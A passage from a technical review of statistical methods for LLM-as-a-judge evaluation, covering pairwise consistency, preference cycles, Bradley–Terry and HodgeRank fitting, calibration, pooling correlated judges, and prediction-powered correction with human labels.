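Brocai and Becker dispute the fourth step, arguing that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the gap between the two items' log-strengths. Reversing a verdict on a pair with a gap of 0.2 has little effect, since the better item should win only 55 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3, the better item should win 95 per cent of the time, so a verdict against it is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake.

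In a simulation, every judge agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60 per cent of pairs, but the judges erred on different pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs far apart in quality, the worse its ranking became.

Brocai and Becker then tested six judges, small models from the GPT-5.4, Ministral and Gemma families, on two sets of 200 texts. Teachers had compared the texts in the first set for readability. The second set consisted of student essays with human grades. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text set, they correlated each consistency measure with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one.

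| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency after a swap, all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Consistency, closest quarter of pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |
| Consistency, most distant quarter of pairs | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Share of non-transitive triples | −0.608 | 0.174 |

Every judge flipped its verdict more often on close pairs than on distant ones. In the extreme case, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22 per cent of the readability pairs (9 per cent of the closest quarter and 46 per cent of the most distant). GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78 per cent. Yet the two models' rankings had almost the same correlation with the teachers' ranking, 0.676 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano.

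The transitivity failures were also mostly harmless. True cycles made up 0.0 per cent of triples in each of the twelve combinations. Triples in which A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C made up at most 4.9 per cent, while those with two ties and a winner ranged from 3.6 to 29.3 per cent. A judge with a threshold would produce the last kind without making any mistake.

This is good evidence that a high flip rate alone shouldn't disqualify a judge, but it doesn't show that overall consistency is uninformative. Correlations of 0.559 and −0.608 are fairly large, and with only twelve points, real relationships of that size often fail to reach significance. The points also aren't independent, because each judge appears twice. Brocai and Becker don't test whether 0.897 is significantly higher than 0.559.

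Part of the 0.897 may come from using human ratings to define distant pairs. If a judge misunderstands what the humans valued, some pairs that the humans rated far apart will seem close to the judge, and it will flip on them. Low consistency on these pairs is then partly a sign of disagreement with the human ranking, which is what the measure is supposed to predict. Consistency on distant pairs is therefore a useful diagnostic, but it requires human ratings, so it can't replace a label-free test.

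The scope is also limited, since the open models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and both corpora are educational texts rather than answers from competing chatbots. Close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of similar models, or when a developer picks the best of several answers from one model, because every pair is close. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will become more important as judges improve.

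The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. The label-free study compared its judges with LLMBar on the easy version, where the answers differ widely in quality. On Brocai and Becker's account, consistency should predict accuracy there too. The judges also ranged widely in ability, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini-2.5-Pro, which makes a correlation easier to find. For a developer without labels, the sensible compromise is probably to measure flips on pairs that are likely to differ widely in quality, such as answers from a very strong model and a very weak one.

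### Cycles that are not noise

A judge can produce a cycle by correctly applying a clear rule, as well as through error or indecision. For example, a cycle can arise if the judge compares three answers in pairs on three criteria and prefers whichever answer in each pair wins on more of them.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

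A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The judge can be certain of all three verdicts and would repeat them every time.

Such cycles exist in real benchmark data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, using six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output. It searched every choice of three measures from the six for cycles in which each model beat the next on at least two of the three, and found at least one in 51 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find when models are compared on both accuracy and efficiency, but not that most comparisons are cyclic.

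A judge can also switch between criteria from one comparison to the next. If it picks one of the three criteria in the table at random each time, it will prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, even though each choice follows a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this kind of explanation for cycles in language models' choices, which researchers usually treat as noise around one ranking. The same may happen in search, where *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links intransitive judgments to queries for which a document can be relevant in several valid ways.

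The label-free study had each judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. This reduced inconsistent pairs by 16.1 per cent and the number of changes needed by 11.0 per cent. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

It is debatable whether real cycles are irrational. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experiments to argue that utility theory, which requires transitivity, often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Either way, a developer who has to rank systems still needs a way to resolve cycles.

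Repeated runs help to distinguish real cycles from noise. Even a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, will produce a cycle in 15 per cent of single runs through the three pairs. But under that model, cycles are equally likely in both directions:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.155 \approx 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.845 \approx 0.076.$$

If the scores in the running example are repeat frequencies, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196, while the reverse cycle has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. Cycles that mostly run one way are evidence against a single scale with random noise. The developer can ask for comparisons on one criterion at a time. If the cycles disappear, the judge was probably combining criteria or switching between them.

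Repeating the comparisons can confirm that a cycle is real but can't remove it. To remove it, the developer has to decide how much each criterion matters. Suppose the best answer on a criterion gets 3 points, the second 2 and the worst 1, with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity. A then scores 2.2, B 2.1 and C 1.7. Comparing the answers by these scores can't produce a cycle because each answer has a single total.

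## Combining graded judgments into rankings

A developer who has only the judge's confidences, and no separate scores for each criterion, has to derive a ranking from the confidences themselves.

### Totals and fitted strengths

The simplest way to rank the answers is to add up each one's confidences. In the running example, A gets 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, B gets 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 and C gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Dividing by the two comparisons per answer gives mean win rates of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, so the ranking is A, B, C.

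The other common method is to fit a Bradley–Terry model with fractional wins, so that a confidence of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win for A and 0.3 of a win for B. Let u be the logarithm of an answer's strength and σ the logistic function. The fit chooses the values of u that maximize

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \Big[c(i,j)\ln\sigma(u_i-u_j) + (1-c(i,j))\ln\sigma(u_j-u_i)\Big].$$

Apart from the sign, this is the soft-label loss for reward models, with one free number per answer instead of a neural network. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the voting site, already allows a vote to take any value from 0 to 1. At the maximum, the wins that the model predicts for each answer add up to the wins that the answer received:

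$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} c(i,j).$$

Adding the same constant to every u doesn't change the differences between them, so we can set their average to zero. The solution for the running example is then about 0.417 for A, 0 for B and −0.417 for C.

| Pair | Reported confidence | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.70 |

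The totals match exactly, but every pair is off by 0.10. The judge gave A a bigger lead over B than over C, and no strengths that rank B above C can reproduce that.

A short loop is enough to compute the fit. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, repeat the update

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)},$$

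where s is the strength itself, w the total of wins including fractions, and n the number of comparisons. If all three answers start at 1, the first round gives 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7, and the second gives 1.39, 0.98 and 0.64. The ratio of A to B settles at 1.52, which is e^0.417. Ding and colleagues used this method to rank research proposals for a neutron source, with Gemini 2.5 Flash comparing every pair and ties counting as half-wins. The correlation with the human reviewers' ranking ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds of proposals.

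When a judge compares every pair equally often, ranking answers by their totals always gives the same order as ranking them by fitted strength, because an answer's predicted total rises with its strength. Ding and colleagues could therefore have got their ranking by counting wins.

In *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), eight open-weight judges with 3 to 9 billion parameters compared every pair of 16 summaries of each news article. The pooled judgments had an average correlation with human rankings of 0.45 using mean win rates and 0.49 using the fractional fit. On complete data, the fit can't change the ranking, so the difference is unlikely to come from the global structure it imposes, which is the researchers' explanation. A likelier cause is that they averaged over both answer orders before fitting, while their formula for the mean win rate uses only one order.

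Fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead of averaging win rates matters when comparisons are missing. Suppose a judge reports 0.6 for A over B and 0.9 for B over C, and never compares A with C. The mean win rates are 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks first because it also faced an easier opponent, even though the judge preferred A to B. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first and predicts that A would beat C with probability 0.93.

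Rounding each confidence to a winner can also prevent a finite fit. In the running example, A then beats both other answers. Raising A's strength always makes those two wins more likely, so the likelihood has no maximum and A's estimated strength grows without limit. Fitting the model then requires a penalty on large strengths, and the size of that penalty determines A's lead. With fractional wins, a finite fit exists whenever all confidences are strictly between 0 and 1 and a chain of comparisons connects all the answers.

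Rounding can still improve the ranking. For six of the eight judges Qian and colleagues tested, the rounded fit agreed better with people than the fractional fit did, probably because the size of those judges' confidences was mostly noise. When the researchers pooled all eight judges, the fractional fit was better, at 0.49 against 0.47.

### How much a single ranking leaves out

The fractional fit returns a ranking however badly it describes the judgments. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that also measures what the ranking leaves out. It has three steps:

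1. Convert each confidence to log-odds.
2. Find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in squared error. If the judge compared every pair, an answer's score is the sum of its log-odds divided by the number of answers.
3. Subtract the score differences from the log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

A's score is (0.847 + 0.405)/3 = 0.418, B's is 0 and C's is −0.418. These scores are almost the same as those from the Bradley–Terry fit.

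| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |

The cyclic part is the same on each step around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. It is a third of the curl, which is Jiang and colleagues' term for the sum of the log-odds around the loop. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would have a curl of zero. In this example, the cyclic part accounts for 35 per cent of the total squared log-odds, and for A against B it is slightly larger than the ranking part. This suggests that a single ranking describes these judgments poorly, even though the rounded verdicts contain no cycle.

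When some pairs are missing, inconsistency can also appear in loops of more than three items. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each with a confidence of 0.7, and compares no other pairs. There are no complete triples to check, yet the judgments are entirely cyclic and the best-fitting scores are all equal. Jiang and colleagues separate this global inconsistency from inconsistency within triples. If most of the inconsistency is within triples, they argue, the coarse order is probably reliable and only the order of close neighbours is in doubt. For example, gourmets' preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all gourmets would still prefer the second group to the first.

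The size of the cyclic part doesn't show what caused it. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as random measurement errors and deletes comparisons until no cycles remain. It reports that even very strong judges produce cycles in up to 6.7 per cent of samples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes instead that cycles come from a mixture of coherent orderings. If so, deleting comparisons discards real preferences.

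HodgeRank is also sensitive to extreme confidences. Suppose c(A,B) = 0.45, c(A,C) = 0.999 and c(B,C) = 0.95. B has the higher total confidence, 1.50 against 1.45, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first. HodgeRank ranks A first, because 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9 and 0.95 has log-odds of 2.9. Jiang and colleagues also allow differences in probability instead of log-odds. On complete data, these differences give the same order as the mean win rate.

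### What miscalibration does to the order

If a judge exaggerates uniformly, so that all its log-odds are twice what they should be, the ranking usually stays the same. For example, confidences of 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.69 for A over C fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Doubling their log-odds turns them into 0.69, 0.69 and 0.84. The gap between neighbouring strengths doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, but the order doesn't change. The exaggeration therefore misleads only readers who use the strengths to estimate win probabilities.

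Exaggerating the confidences can change the order if they don't fit the model. Suppose a calibrated judge reports c(A,B) = 0.45, c(A,C) = 0.90 and c(B,C) = 0.78. A's total is 1.35 and B's is 1.33, so A comes first. Doubling the log-odds raises A's total to 1.39 and B's to 1.53, which puts B first. Exaggeration, which is most extreme when confidences are rounded to 0 or 1, shrinks the difference between a clear win and an overwhelming one, so B's narrow win over A counts for relatively more.

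Exaggeration that varies with the topic is more dangerous. Suppose system X should get 0.60 against system Y on coding prompts and 0.35 on poetry, and the two topics are equally common. The average is 0.475, so Y is ahead. A judge that doubles its log-odds only on coding prompts reports 0.69 and 0.35, which average 0.52, so X moves ahead. The same reversal happens if the two scores come from two different judges and only the one that favors X exaggerates.

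A preference for length can reverse a ranking too. In the model of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, the log-odds of a judge's verdict are

$$k\,(u_i - u_j) + h(x_i, x_j),$$

where u is now the strength according to people, k the judge's sensitivity to differences in strength, and h a bias that depends on features x of the two answers, such as length and formatting. A k above 1 is uniform exaggeration. If people prefer X to Y 55 per cent of the time, but Y writes longer answers and the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer one, X's win rate falls to 43 per cent. Collecting more verdicts from this judge only makes the wrong figure more precise.

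Zhou and colleagues estimate k and h from older systems that both people and the judge have compared, then use the estimates to place a new system on the human scale before anyone has voted on it. In their tests on Chatbot Arena data, this method had the lowest errors of those they compared. It assumes that the judge treats the new system's answers as it treated the old ones. Uncertainty from the old human votes also carries over to the new system's placement. If k could be either 0.8 or 1 given those votes, a gap of 0.8 in the judge's log-odds could correspond to a human gap of 1 or 0.8, and collecting more judge comparisons won't resolve the ambiguity.

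### Pooling several judges

Suppose 100 judges all report 0.6 for A over B, while in a second panel 60 judges report 1 and 40 report 0. Both panels average 0.6, but if the judges had to vote, the first panel would choose A unanimously and the second would split 60–40. The judges in the first panel all have a weak preference, while those in the second are all certain, and at least 40 of them are wrong if one answer is really better. Qian and colleagues show that a fractional fit to all the judges' reports is equivalent to a fit to their averages, so both panels produce the same strengths. Storing the standard deviation, which is 0 for the first panel and 0.49 for the second, preserves the difference.

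Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gives confident judges more influence.

| Two judges report | Average probability | Average log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.999 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

For the panel of 60 ones and 40 zeros, the average log-odds is undefined, because 1 and 0 have infinite log-odds. If we cap the reports at 0.99 and 0.01, the average converts back to a probability of 0.71, but this depends on the cap. Averaging probabilities is safer when some judges overstate their confidence. When a developer enters each judge's report separately, HodgeRank averages the log-odds, so it depends more on good calibration than the fractional fit does.

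Both averages are too cautious when judges have independent evidence. Suppose each of two judges is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When both choose A, A is better with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, but either average would be 0.7. Adding the log-odds gives the correct probability in this case. If the second judge repeats the first one's reasoning, adding the log-odds counts the same evidence twice, and 0.7 is right.

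Language models are much closer to repeating one another than to independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between two sentences. The reference was the majority label of 100 people for each item. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

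independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, against 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. On a pairwise preference task, the nine were worth 2.0 votes.

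Part of this correlation may come from the reference. If people are nearly split on an item and most judges give the minority answer, Kohli's method counts this as a shared error, even though both answers may be defensible. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed to account for this, but it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shopping, found similar dependence between judges. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than every individual judge, so a panel can be worthwhile even though its size is not a measure of its reliability.

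Weighting the judges is another option. Qian and colleagues divide the gap in strength by a separate number for each judge and estimate these numbers along with the strengths, without human labels. Judges that contradict themselves less generally get more weight. The weighting raised the average correlation with people from 0.494 to 0.505 on the news summaries, and from 0.585 to 0.598 on dialogue. These gains are small. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on the summaries by itself, though a developer without labels wouldn't have known to pick it. Because the weights depend on consistency rather than accuracy, the method can't correct a preference for long answers that most of the judges share.

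### How uncertain the ranking is

The usual standard error for n votes with an average of p, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, doesn't apply when confidences are counted as fractional wins. The formula assumes independent votes that are each 0 or 1, while a confidence can be a value in between, such as 0.7.

When applied to confidence scores, the formula for votes can give a standard error that is too large or too small. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y once on each of 200 prompts, and its average confidence in X is 0.6. The formula gives a standard error of 0.035. If the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05 across prompts, the correct figure is 0.05/√200 = 0.004. If we run the judge ten times on every prompt, the formula treats the 2,000 scores as separate votes and gives 0.011, even though there are still only 200 prompts. If the average score for a prompt has a standard deviation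 of 0.3 across prompts, the correct figure is 0.3/√200 = 0.021, almost twice as large.

Resampling prompts avoids both mistakes:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every judgment attached to each prompt, including repeated runs, swapped orders, other judges and other pairs of systems.
3. Refit the strengths.
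4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results.

Kohli resamples whole items in this way and notes that the interval holds only for these judges. The interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts were sampled, but not for a bias that affects every prompt. The three answers in the running example all respond to one prompt, so resampling can't show how their authors would do on others.

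Ranks on real leaderboards can be very uncertain. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the plausible ranks of the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 ran from 1 to 29. Even a narrow interval doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searches for the few most influential votes and shows that removing them can change which models are at the top.

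Unequal sampling can change the ranking even with unlimited data. Evaluation sites often compare some pairs more than others, for example to place a new model quickly. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would affect only the precision of the estimates. When the model is wrong, Sargent and colleagues point out, the pairs compared most often have more influence on the fitted strengths. In the running example, system A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.6. Suppose a site compares A with C and B with C ten times as often as A with B. The fitted strength of B is then 0.73 above C's, while A's is only 0.51 above C's, so B ranks first instead of A. Dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair restores the order that equal sampling would give. A site can do this only if it records those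 probabilities and gives every pair some chance of selection.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

If the aim is to estimate how often people prefer X, a small sample of human verdicts can remove the judge's bias. The technique, called prediction-powered inference, uses n prompts that only the judge has compared and m prompts that both the judge and people have compared. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate for a win rate as

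$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(c_j - y_j).$$

Here y is 1 if the human prefers X and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts for c, but the formula works equally well with confidences. The first term is the judge's average on the large sample, and the second is how much the judge differed from people on the small sample.

Suppose the judge's average confidence in X is 0.62 on 1,000 prompts. On 100 others its average is 0.60, while people choose X 54 per cent of the time. The judge is 0.06 too favourable to X, so the corrected win rate is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56. If the judge's confidences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and its errors one of 0.4, the standard error is

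$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{1000}+\frac{0.4^2}{100}} \approx 0.041.$$

The 100 human verdicts alone would give 0.54 with a standard error of 0.050. The judge alone would give a more precise estimate, 0.62 with a standard error of 0.009, but of the wrong quantity.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how far to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar c_{\text{judge only}} - \bar c_{\text{labelled}}).$$

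The bars denote averages. With λ = 1 this is the previous estimate, and with λ = 0 the judge's reports drop out. The best λ is the covariance of the judge's reports with the human verdicts, divided by the variance of the reports and multiplied by n/(n + m). In the example, the best λ is about 0.9.

The choice of λ matters a great deal for weak judges. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model agreed with people on 68.34 per cent of arena comparisons. At that rate, for two evenly matched systems and yes-or-no verdicts, the judge's errors have a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the human verdicts, so using λ = 1 would be worse than ignoring the judge. With the best λ and unlimited judge verdicts, the standard error falls by only 7 per cent, the same reduction as from collecting about 16 per cent more human votes. The paper's remedy is to train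 a classifier to pick out comparisons on which the judge is likely to agree with people.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, divides by the judge's rate of correct verdicts when people prefer one system plus its rate when they prefer the other, minus 1. If both rates are 68 per cent, the divisor is about 0.36, so any chance error in the judge's win rate becomes almost three times as large. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

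Adding more judge data soon stops helping, because the size of the human sample limits how precise the estimate can be. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) estimated the share of relevant results in a shopping search from 30 queries with human labels. The standard error was 4.45 percentage points with the human labels alone, 3.45 with a judge's scores for 300 more queries, and 4.45 again with scores for 60,000. With a well-chosen λ, extra data shouldn't make the estimate worse, so part of this pattern is probably noise or a poor λ.

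*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) was the first to use this technique to find each model's plausible range of ranks. Sargent and colleagues extend it to Bradley–Terry strengths and to sites that choose pairs adaptively. In their simulations, their method reduced the cost of an evaluation by up to 53 per cent at the same precision. They also prove that a site with an imperfect judge must keep collecting some randomly chosen human comparisons. In all these methods, the labelled prompts must be representative, because a correction based only on easy prompts will be wrong for hard ones.

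### Strengths from different prompts

Leaderboards can compare systems across prompts because the same systems answer many of them. Individual answers can't be compared across prompts in this way, because a judge compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* notes that the usual preference datasets fall into disconnected groups, one for each prompt.

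The strengths within each group have no fixed zero, so they can't be compared across groups. If three excellent answers to one prompt and three terrible answers to another produce the same confidences, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, both sets get strengths of 0.417, 0 and −0.417. The best terrible answer then scores as high as the best excellent one. A reward model trained on such pairs has the same problem, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. Training therefore provides no basis for a rule such as "accept any answer with a reward above 2".

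The September 2026 paper *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* repairs this for search results. A language model first compares the documents that a search returned, and a fractional Bradley–Terry fit gives each one a strength u. The model then checks each document against five yes-or-no criteria, from "is the topic related?" to "is the treatment thorough?". The criteria are the same for every query, which provides the missing link. The probability that a document passes criterion k is

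$$\sigma\big(\gamma_k(\tau u + \alpha - \beta_k)\big),$$

where β is the criterion's difficulty and γ how sharply it separates good documents from bad. Each query has its own α, which sets the zero, and its own τ, which sets the scale. The scale needs repair too, because the same gap in strength can be a large difference in relevance for one query and a small one for another. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles of queries, τ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72.

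The criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16. If τ is 1 for both prompts in the example, and α is 2 for the excellent answers and −1 for the terrible ones, the two answers with a strength of 0.417 move to 2.417 and −0.583. Their probabilities of passing the criterion are then 0.88 and 0.18.

The repair was tested against grades from 46 people who judged documents without seeing the scores. It raised the correlation across queries between average score and average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. All of the gain came from α and τ, since the repair never changes the order within a query. The original correlation was well above zero, probably because each strength is relative to a large pool of mostly irrelevant documents, whose average serves as a rough common standard that a set of three chatbot answers would lack.

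The same model supplies both the comparisons and the rubric answers, so if it is too lenient on one topic, α will be too high for that topic. The criteria are specific to search, so applying the method to chatbot answers would require a new rubric, with criteria ranging from those nearly every answer passes to those few pass.
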